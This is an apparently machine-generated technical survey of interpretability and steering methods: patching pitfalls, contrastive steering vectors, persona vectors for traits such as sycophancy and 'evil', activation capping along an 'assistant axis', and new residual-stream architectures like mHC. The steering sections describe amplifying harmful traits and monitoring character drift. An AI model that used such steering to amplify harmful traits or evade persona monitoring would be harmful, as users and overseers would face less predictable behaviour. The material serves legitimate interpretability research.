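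If we remove a direction from the stream, later layers may write it back. One remedy is to remove it again after every later layer, much as Gurnee and colleagues clamped J-space coordinates. If the output changes only under repeated removal, later layers were probably restoring the direction. But repeated removal also disturbs the stream more, so it needs a control that removes random directions in the same way.

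### States the model never produces

Even a patch that uses only natural vectors can create an unnatural one. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on a circle of radius 1, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies well outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that for almost any shape the set of natural vectors could have, patching coordinates must eventually produce a vector outside it. They also measured how far vectors move from the natural set under three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, using SAE reconstructions, and patching a learned subspace.

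Some departures are harmless. If a patch changes only directions that later layers ignore, the output stays the same. Others produce the expected answer by a route the model never normally uses. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a small network has these natural inputs:

- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

One of the network's neurons computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄), which is 0 for all four inputs. The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the neuron's activation to 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network now outputs class A, as the researcher hoped, but only because of a neuron whose activation is 0 for every real member of class A.

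Whether this matters depends on the claim. The experiment shows that adding the vector changes the output to class A, but not how the network normally recognises class A. The same unnatural vector may also be harmless in one context and change the output in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far the altered vectors differ from natural ones.

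They also tried to reduce the problem when learning a subspace to patch, by penalizing patched vectors for their distance from the average of natural vectors with the intended combination of properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched vectors closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. But bringing them closer doesn't guarantee that the model uses its normal mechanism.

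### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Methods that search for a subspace are especially likely to find such routes. One common method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find directions that produce a desired answer when replaced. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a patch can succeed by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with a normally dormant pathway.

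For example, suppose a stream has width 3. Coordinate 1 indicates whether a noun is singular (−1) or plural (1), but no later layer reads it. Coordinate 2 is always 0 in normal runs. Coordinate 3 also indicates the noun's number, and the model uses it to choose the verb. The model's score for a plural verb is x₃ + 3x₂.

A singular noun gives h = (−1, 0, −1) and a plural noun gives h′ = (1, 0, 1). Their components along u = (0.71, 0.71, 0) are −0.71 and 0.71, so patching this component from the plural run into the singular one adds 1.41u, or about (1, 1, 0), and produces (0, 1, −1). The score rises from −1 to 2, and the model chooses a plural verb. The patch leaves coordinate 3 unchanged, even though u now seems to be the model's representation of number. Patching coordinate 1 or coordinate 2 alone would not have changed the score. One check is therefore to drop the part of u that later layers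 ignore and see whether the patch still works.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

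This dispute is hard to settle in an ordinary model because nobody knows which mechanism is the real one. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and disabling them showed which interventions depended on them. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successful patches found by searching the altered models relied mainly on planted pathways, except when the planted changes kept every neuron within its normal range. On subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from under 8% in GPT-2 to 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

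Measuring how far a patched vector lies from natural ones did not reveal the problem. On the pronoun task, two such measures did worse than chance in every model, perhaps because a planted pathway could alter the answer with a smaller change than the real mechanism needed. Liu and Chen had more success rerunning each patch while keeping every later-layer neuron at the final position within its range in normal runs with the same answer. If this greatly reduces the model's preference for the answer, the patch probably relied on abnormal activity.

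Another remedy is to penalise unusual activity in later layers during the search. Without the penalty, nearly all successful pronoun patches in GPT-2 relied on the more visible planted pathways. With it, under 5% did, though the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not help much when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carry the real signal. The remaining successes still relied almost entirely on the planted pathways.

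In unmodified models, standard interventions rarely seemed to have this problem. At most 0.8% of successful ones depended on neurons outside their normal range, and for whole-vector patches the figure was 0.0% in every model and task. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the main direction of variation and the direction an ordinary search had found. On subject-verb agreement, 49 of its 154 successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. These figures suggest that dormant pathways are mainly a risk for optimised patches. However, the test caught at most 2.6% of planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

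## Steering a model by adding vectors

Patching replaces a stream vector with one from another run. Steering adds a fixed vector instead, so h becomes

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and the number α sets its strength. A negative α pushes the output the opposite way.

### From contrasting texts to a vector

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a simple steering method, activation addition, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracted one stream vector from the other at a chosen layer. They then added a multiple of the difference to the stream while the model processed a new prompt, which worked best at middle layers.

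A single pair gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs:

1. Write multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour, such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), and the other doesn't.
2. Append the letter of each answer to the question in turn, and record the stream vector at that letter.
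3. Average the differences over all N questions: v = (1/N) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻), where h_i⁺ comes from the answer that shows the behaviour.
4. Add αv at one layer, at every position after the user's prompt.
5. Try several layers and strengths on new questions, and measure both the behaviour and the quality of the text.

In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer that accepts changes to the model rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with α = 1 and fell to 0.45 with α = −1. Steering also added to the effect of a system prompt that asked for this behaviour, raising the probability from 0.79 to 0.93. Steering barely changed sycophancy, and adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed little. Larger multipliers made the model's free-form answers worse, so Panickssery and colleagues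 limited the strength.

The same α can be weak in one layer and strong in another, because the length of the stream vectors varies between layers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds c × μ × v/|v|, where μ is the average length of the stream vectors at that layer. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half that average length.

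### How a confound enters the vector

A difference of means contains every average difference between the two sets of texts, including those the researcher didn't intend. Take a stream of width 2 in which coordinate 1 is 2 for a sycophantic answer and 0 otherwise. Coordinate 2 is 1 if the answer letter is A and −1 if it is B. Suppose the sycophantic answer is A in three questions out of four:

| Question | Sycophantic answer | Other answer | Difference |
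|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | (2, 1) | (0, −1) | (2, 2) |
| 4 | (2, −1) | (0, 1) | (2, −2) |
| Average | (2, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (2, 1) |

The vector should be (2, 0), but it comes out as (2, 1), which also pushes the model towards answering A. Using two questions of each kind balances the letters and gives (2, 0). Real models have this confound too. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their residual stream vectors by answer letter, but the vectors clustered by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers.

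Balancing doesn't help researchers who use the direction along which the differences vary most. In the balanced version, every difference has a 2 in coordinate 1 and either 2 or −2 in coordinate 2, so the differences vary only along coordinate 2. This method would return (0, 1), the direction for the letter. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the resulting direction is nearly perpendicular to the right one.

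Balancing is also impossible if the confound always accompanies the behaviour. If every sycophantic answer is warm in tone, the vector will contain warmth, and removing it requires texts in which sycophancy and warmth vary separately.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the procedure for character traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and "evil", and called the results persona vectors. The method needs only a description of the trait. The model answers a set of questions both when told to show the trait and when told to do the opposite. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the method uses only answers that pass both thresholds. The persona vector is the average stream vector over the tokens of the answers that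 show the trait, minus the same average for the opposite answers.

These directions can form very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Some worked after 0.22% of the training, and vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model. This suggests that later training preserves the directions rather than creating them. The vector for evil reached full strength early, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The directions may form even earlier than these results show, because the method works only once a model can write coherent answers.

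Steering amplifies some traits much more than others. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two open models. In Qwen3-8B, steering amplified 28 traits, 24 were already strong without it, and one resisted steering. In gpt-oss-20b, the numbers were 18, 29 and 6. Every trait related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, was already strong in both models. The split between amplifiable and already strong traits partly reflects the 100-point scale, since a trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points. When Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once to Qwen3-8B, two amplifiable traits sometimes suppressed each other, but this never happened when one of the traits was strong by default.

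Persona vectors can also be used to monitor a model, because measuring the stream's component along v doesn't change the stream. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They computed an axis for each model by subtracting the average role vector from the average vector for its normal answers. The component along this axis measures how close a model is to its usual assistant character, and low values predicted harmful or bizarre behaviour. Coding and how-to questions kept the models in character. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, often moved them away from it.

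Lu and colleagues also used the axis for a gentler kind of steering, activation capping. It changes the stream only when the component along the axis is outside its normal range, and then moves that component back to the edge of the range. Capping reduced harmful and bizarre answers without making the models less capable. Other researchers have found that refusal, too, depends on a small number of directions.

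A third use is preventative steering, which adds a trait's vector while the model trains on data that would teach it that trait. The vector already supplies the trait, so training should build less of it into the weights, and removing the vector afterwards should remove much of the trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested this on three Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). Without steering, training on examples of sycophancy or hallucination raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering reduced the scores only partly, and hallucination stayed at 70% or above in all three models even at the highest steering strength.

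Subtracting the vector from the original models while they generated text brought the scores below 6%. But these models had never trained on the bad data, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. In one case, subtracting the vector also reduced coherence to 40%.

Within each series of steering strengths, preventative steering changed MMLU scores by at most 2.1 percentage points, but it changed how often the models refused unsafe requests by an amount that depended on the trait. A stable score on a knowledge test therefore does not show that steering has no side effects.

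### Prompting is hard to beat

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors from several sources on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Most methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. A judge model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it addressed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero in any of them gives 0.

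The table also shows how well each method detects the concept in a text, measured as the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Source of the vector | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | None | Not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | Gradient training for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
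| Difference of means | Labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Direction of the feature with a matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Weights of the probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Gradient training for steering only | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but steered much worse. One likely reason is that a probe gives more weight to coordinates with little noise. Suppose the two classes differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and the noise is normally distributed with variance 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The best linear classifier then weights the second coordinate 100 times as heavily. This weighting helps detection, but adding the vector to the stream hardly changes the first coordinate, which later layers may depend on.

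The two gradient-trained vectors also had very different scores, so the training objective matters. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trains the vector at randomly chosen strengths. It rewards the model for preferring the steered answer when the intervention is positive and the original answer when it is negative. J-lens vectors also come from gradients, but they are computed from average derivatives rather than from examples of a concept.

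The SAE result is partly due to poor feature labels. Wu and colleagues note that their automatic labels often describe single tokens and miss broader concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to help choose and label SAE features, and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. This makes SAE features more competitive, but they lose the advantage of not needing labelled data.

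Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer an explanation for the success of prompting. They ran the same answer through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the stream vectors token by token. The prompt changed the stream strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method instead adds

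α × ReLU(w · h + b) × v

where training chooses w, b and v to imitate the effect of the prompt. If w · h + b is 3 at one token and −1 at the next, the first receives 3αv and the second nothing. The formula is that of a single MLP neuron with read vector w and write vector v. This method beat earlier kinds of steering on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that adding a prompt token and steering an existing token can, under certain conditions, produce exactly the same output from an attention head. The prompt token gives later attention heads an additional key and value to read, while steering changes the key and value at the existing token's position. In tests on four models, steering only one or a few tokens often controlled the behaviour about as well as steering all of them, and preserved more of the model's general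 ability.

Prompting still looks better than steering once one counts side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, measuring effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and more. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without causing more overall damage. In the larger model, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers every layer raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but caused some degradation elsewhere. When the prompts were in other languages, the intended effect often remained, but relevance and fluency fell further. Steering still has the advantage that its strength can vary continuously, which is difficult with a prompt.

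### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average but fail on many inputs. If 60% of inputs move by 2 in the wanted direction and 40% move by 1 in the opposite direction, the average gain is 0.8. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how the logit difference between the two answers changed as α rose from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets, the difference moved the wrong way for almost half the questions.

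Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters A and B when they made the vectors, which removes the letter from the average, as in the two-dimensional example. Yet some vectors still worked better when the wanted answer was A, and others when it was B. Balancing the data can't correct this, because the bias is in how the model responds to the vector. Much of the remaining variation had no known cause. The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model. Vectors also tended to work less well when the system prompt or the user's instructions changed.

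Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found two measurements, both available before steering, that predict which behaviours are hard to steer. One is the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference. If the pairs disagree too much, the average describes none of them. The other is how well the stream vectors for the two kinds of answer separate along v. Across 36 of the same datasets in Llama 2 7B, steering moved about a third of the questions the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

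Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree more closely, but the resulting vectors were about as unreliable as before. Braun concludes that for some behaviours, no single direction is a good approximation. If so, collecting more pairs for those behaviours would make the average more precise but not more useful.

### Strong steering and curved paths

In AxBench, increasing the steering strength made answers less relevant to the instruction with every steering method Wu and colleagues used. Normalisation probably contributes, because a long added vector shrinks everything else the sublayers read. In earlier layers, very strong steering weakened even the intended concept.

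Adding a vector moves the stream in a straight line, which can also give it values it never normally takes. On the circle that represents the days of the week, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22% of the radius from the centre and corresponds to no day. The path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering along a curve with steering along a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions whose answers were days, months, letters or ages. They averaged the residual stream vectors at layer 28 for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's stream vector with points along either the curve or a straight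 line. On the day questions, the model's preferred answer changed smoothly from one day to the next when they followed the curve. When they followed the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the outputs were by calculating their distance from the probabilities the model gives without intervention. The total distance was 2.8 times smaller on average for the curved paths than for the straight ones. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for stream vectors that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The vectors they found followed the curve more closely than the straight line, but the fit was far from perfect, especially for ages.

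*Curveball Steering* (2026) reports a similar effect in artificial data whose curvature can be set exactly. Steering along a straight line worked when the curvature was low and failed badly when it was high, and the failure got worse as the steering got stronger. Steering along a curve, however, requires knowing its shape. A curve is easy to fit for days or ages because they have an obvious order, but it is much less clear what curve, if any, a trait such as sycophancy would follow.

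Some models partly recover from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to steer Llama 3.3 70B off topic. In 3.8% of cases, the output broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. This happened less often in smaller models. Setting 26 SAE features to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, so these features seem to contribute to the recovery. This recovery could protect a model against harmful steering, but it could also interfere with useful steering.

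### Different vectors with the same effect

If two very different vectors steer a model equally well, success can't tell us which of them the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show how this can happen. For a small α, steering changes the logits by approximately

α J v

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the stream vector. If J v₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v. For example, if the output depends only on coordinate 1, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) do the same thing, although their cosine similarity is only 0.2.

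A real model is unlikely to ignore any direction completely in every context, but differences too small to notice would be enough. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector hardly changed the results. This is weak evidence, because random directions usually have little effect. They also compared differences of means with the main direction of variation in the same data. The two had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 but similar effects on the output. This is informative only if each vector has a substantial effect, since two vectors with no effect would also produce similar outputs.

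Braun's experiments give better evidence. Vectors from seven kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet all shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. Similarly, the earliest usable persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. But unrelated vectors in such a large space are nearly perpendicular, so 0.3 means the vectors share a considerable component. That component could cause the effect in both cases.

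*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes training several vectors for the same reasoning task, each perpendicular to the ones before. Accuracy fell with each additional vector, so the later vectors could not fully replace the earlier ones.

Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to some part of v, at the chosen strength and on the tested prompts. The model may not normally represent the trait along v, since the effect could come from a confound in the texts or from a pathway that ordinary text never activates. The effect at one strength may not even predict the effect at another, as Hewitt's single vector produced four behaviours at four lengths.

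The case is stronger when the component along v also follows the trait in unsteered text, and when changes within the component's normal range alter the behaviour. The Assistant Axis comes closest to meeting both conditions. The component along its axis predicted changes of character in unsteered conversations, and capping that component made the models more stable while keeping it within its usual range. But a nearby direction might have worked as well.

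## Architectures that change the stream

Researchers developed lenses, patching and steering for models with one stream per position, to which every sublayer adds its output at full strength. Several large models released in 2026 no longer work this way. Their designers changed the stream to improve predictions, and they had three complaints about the standard design:

- **Fixed width.** Every sublayer reads and writes vectors as wide as the stream, so widening the stream makes all the weight matrices larger.
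- **Equal weights.** Every sublayer receives the same sum, in which all earlier outputs count equally. Once outputs have been added together, a later layer can't separate them again unless they lie in different subspaces.
- **Growing length.** As the stream gets longer, later sublayers have to write larger vectors to have the same effect.

### Several streams per position

Defa Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections in 2024 to make the stream larger without enlarging the sublayers. The model keeps n streams at each position, usually four, and starts by copying the token's embedding into all of them. If the streams are the rows of a matrix X, each sublayer F updates them by

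X_(l+1) = H_res X_l + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X_l)

H_pre holds n numbers that combine the streams into one vector of ordinary width, which is the sublayer's input. H_post holds n numbers that determine how much of the sublayer's output goes to each stream. H_res is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams. The model computes all these numbers at each position from the current streams.

For example, take two streams of width 2, (2, 0) and (0, 4), with H_pre = (0.5, 0.5). The sublayer reads (1, 2). Suppose its output is (1, 1), H_post is (1, 0.5), and H_res has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). Mixing turns the streams into (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 3), and adding the output, scaled by H_post for each stream, gives (2.5, 2) and (1, 3.5).

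The mixing matrix is also the main danger, because the model applies one at every sublayer and repeated mixing can make values grow or shrink exponentially. If H_res has the rows (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), and both streams have a 1 in some coordinate, each has 1.2 there after one mix. After 60 mixes, each has 1.2⁶⁰, or about 56,000. If each row adds up to 0.8 instead, each has about 0.0000015 after 60 mixes. An ordinary skip connection avoids both problems because it multiplies the old content by exactly 1.

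In *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this instability in a model with 27 billion parameters. The product of its mixing matrices could amplify a signal by a factor of about 3,000, and the training loss jumped at around step 12,000. Removing the mixing would have lost most of the benefit, because in their preliminary tests learned mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and also learning the read and write weights brought the total to 0.027.

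### DeepSeek's constrained version

Xie and colleagues keep the mixing between streams but allow only doubly stochastic matrices, which have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. They call this manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. With a single stream, the only such matrix is the number 1, which gives the ordinary skip connection.

Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't make any stream longer than the longest one before it. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the same limit holds over any number of layers.

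To produce such a matrix, the model starts from unrestricted numbers and raises e to the power of each, which makes them positive. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm then alternately divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum:

| Step | First row | Second row | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 |
| Divide the columns | (0.80, 0.50) | (0.20, 0.50) | 1.30 and 0.70 | 1 and 1 |
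| Divide the rows | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.29, 0.71) | 1 and 1 | 0.90 and 1.10 |
| After many rounds | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds, so the column sums are slightly off. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest amplification across layers was about 1.6.

A side effect of the constraint is that repeated mixing can make the streams more alike. For example, the matrix with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) halves the difference between two streams each time it is applied, so ten applications reduce the difference to about a thousandth of its original size. To keep information in only one stream, the model has to learn matrices close to the identity or keep writing different amounts to each stream.

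The constraint also doesn't limit what the sublayers write. In mHC the write weights range from 0 to 2. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model with 314 billion parameters, describes how weights above 1 repeatedly amplified sublayer outputs until large outliers built up. The model's developers gradually lowered the maximum weight from 2 to 1 during training.

### Gains and costs

DeepSeek compared 27-billion-parameter models with mHC and with an ordinary residual stream. The mHC model's final loss was 0.021 lower, and its accuracy was higher on MMLU (63.4% versus 59.0%) and on the school mathematics test GSM8K (53.8% versus 46.7%). A model with unconstrained hyper-connections scored almost as well, at 63.0% and 53.2%, so the constraint matters more for stable training than for accuracy.

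Using four streams adds little arithmetic, but moving them in and out of memory is slow. A straightforward implementation moves 34 numbers per coordinate at each sublayer, compared with 3 for an ordinary stream. With specially written code, DeepSeek limited the increase in training time to 6.7%.

An outside test was less favourable. In *Hyperloop Transformers*, Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026) trained mHC models without such code. The largest, with 2 billion parameters, processed 40% fewer tokens per second than an ordinary transformer, and mHC lowered perplexity only from 8.60 to 8.57. In the smallest model, mHC had a small advantage after 12.5 billion training tokens, but this was gone after 100 billion (a perplexity of 12.16 against 12.15). These models are much smaller than DeepSeek's, so the results don't rule out greater gains in larger models.

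*xHC* (2026) reports that increasing the number of streams from 4 to 16 in a 2.5-billion-parameter mHC model lowered the loss by only 0.006 but required 32% more training computation. The proposed explanation is that each sublayer produces only one output vector, so all 16 streams receive scaled copies of it. The paper's own design has 16 streams but updates only four at a time, and it adds features from neighbouring tokens to the MLPs' outputs. In an 18-billion-parameter model, this design reached a loss of 1.758, compared with 1.776 for mHC and 1.799 for an ordinary stream.

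### Attention over earlier outputs

Another approach drops the running sum. In the Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026), each sublayer can read the embedding and every earlier output separately. If v_0 is the embedding and v_i the output of sublayer i, then sublayer l reads

h_l = Σ_i α_i v_i, where α_i is proportional to e raised to w_l · RMSNorm(v_i)

The weights α_i add up to 1. The query w_l is a learned vector that is the same for every token, but the weights still vary with the text because the outputs do. All queries start at zero, which makes h_l a plain average at the beginning of training.

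Suppose the embedding is (1, 0), the first two outputs are (0, 4) and (2, 2), and the query is (1, 0). RMSNorm turns the three vectors into (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (1, 1), so their scores are 1.41, 0 and 1, and softmax gives weights of 0.53, 0.13 and 0.35. The sublayer's input, h_l, is the weighted average of the original vectors, about (1.22, 1.21). An ordinary stream would contain their sum, (3, 6). Because h_l is an average, it can't be longer than the longest vector it combines, however deep the model is.

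Keeping every output takes substantial computing resources when a large model is spread over many processors. The "block" version therefore adds outputs normally within each group of sublayers and applies attention only to the roughly eight group totals. It increased training time by less than 4% and the delay in generating text by less than 2%. The Kimi Team estimates that an ordinary model would need 1.25 times as much computation to reach the same loss.

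They also compared several designs in a 16-layer model:

| Design | Loss |
|---|---|
| DenseFormer, an earlier method with fixed weights for past outputs | 1.767 |
| Ordinary residual stream | 1.766 |
| Attention over the embedding and the last eight outputs | 1.764 |
| Attention over all outputs, with fixed weights | 1.749 |
| mHC | 1.747 |
| Block version | 1.746 |
| Attention over all outputs | 1.737 |

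The Kimi Team cites DenseFormer's result as evidence that the weights must depend on the text. But their own version with fixed weights achieved more than half of the full gain, so weighting past outputs unequally seems to provide much of the benefit, even when the weights are fixed. Including much earlier outputs also matters, since using only the last eight barely helped.

The weights show that sublayers still read mostly from the one immediately before them. The embedding keeps some weight throughout the network, particularly for attention sublayers, and a few layers also read from much earlier outputs.

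Softmax over depth may also bring back the familiar problem of attention sinks and outliers. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports both in these models, and proposes changing the softmax over tokens and the softmax over depth so that neither has to select anything.

### Layers that can erase

To erase something from an ordinary stream, a layer must write its exact negative. The mixing in mHC doesn't make this easier, because it only moves content between streams and leaves their total unchanged. Attention over depth lets a layer ignore an earlier output, but later layers can still read it.

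A method called Deep Delta Learning makes erasure a separate operation. For a stream vector x, its update can be written as

x − β(k · x)k + βvk

where k is a direction, v the new value along it, and β sets how much to replace. With x = (5, 3), k = (1, 0), v = 2 and β = 1, the result is (2, 3). An ordinary sublayer would have had to write exactly (−3, 0).

Vemula used the same kind of erasure in the working stream of the two-stream models that still developed massive activations. This didn't improve their predictions. At 290 million parameters, all four designs compared, including the standard transformer, had perplexities between 55.4 and 57.7. This is weak evidence against erasure, since the models were small and Vemula built them to study outliers.

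### Which models use these designs

DeepSeek's own models are the most prominent ones that use mHC. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two of them, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. Motif 3 uses the modified version with four streams.

*Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses Attention Residuals, which the same company developed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses the block version, with blocks of four transformer layers. Its developers tested this on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and found that it lowered the loss by about 0.017, which supports the Kimi Team's results.

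Adoption by large models shows that these methods can be trained at scale, but it is little evidence of how much they help. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 also changed their attention mechanisms and other parts, so their benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of the new residual connections. Other recent models, such as Muse Glimmer, still use a single stream.

### What each stream carries

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams to find out whether the streams hold different information. They set two streams to zero at one layer, measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, then restored one of the two and measured again. If the change falls from 2 nats to 0.5, for example, the restored stream has recovered 75%. The table gives averages over layers.

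| Streams set to zero | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

Restoring stream 1 always recovered less than restoring the stream paired with it, so the model seems to depend on stream 1 least. Streams 1 and 3 looked alike but differed in importance, so the similarity between streams didn't reveal this. In a separate patching test, streams 0 and 2 had the largest effects on the output.

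Peng and colleagues interpret the high recovery for streams 0 and 2 as a sign that either can largely replace the other, but it may simply result from the measure they used. For small changes, that measure grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams each contribute 1 to the same logit, removing both increases the measure four times as much as removing one, so restoring either recovers 75% even though neither replaces the other.

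The experiment also held the mixing matrices at their normal values. In ordinary use, the model would compute new ones from the damaged streams, and these could compensate for the damage or make it worse. The model was weak at recalling facts, passing the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 prompts, so the streams might have different roles in a stronger model.

Streams may specialise little unless training encourages it. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) added two or four streams to ModernBERT, a model that encodes text for search. When all the streams served both training goals, matching words and matching meanings, they stayed highly similar throughout. When each goal had its own streams, the two groups diverged in the last layers and search results improved. The streams began as exact copies and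 the additional training was short, which favours similarity. The improvement remained when the researchers replaced the mixing matrices with the identity, so at least this kind of specialisation doesn't need mixing between streams.

### What happens to lenses, patching and steering

Splitting the logits into contributions still works in mHC. Mixing combines whole streams without changing the directions within them, so each stream is still a weighted sum of the embedding and the sublayer outputs. If the model adds up its streams before the unembedding, one can record these weights and calculate each output's contribution. The same is true of attention over depth, but removing one output there changes the softmax weights of all the others, just as removing a component changes the divisor in the final normalisation.

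Patching has to cover more vectors. In mHC, earlier layers can affect the prediction only through the n streams at all positions, so replacing one stream leaves the original information in the others. With full attention over depth, replacing a sublayer's input doesn't cut off the earlier layers, because later sublayers read the earlier outputs directly. A complete patch must replace every stored output. In the block version, it must replace the block totals and the current partial sum, which are at most ten vectors per position in the Kimi Team's 48-billion-parameter test model. In the *xHC* design, MLPs also write information from neighbouring tokens, so blocking attention between two positions no longer guarantees that no information passes between them.

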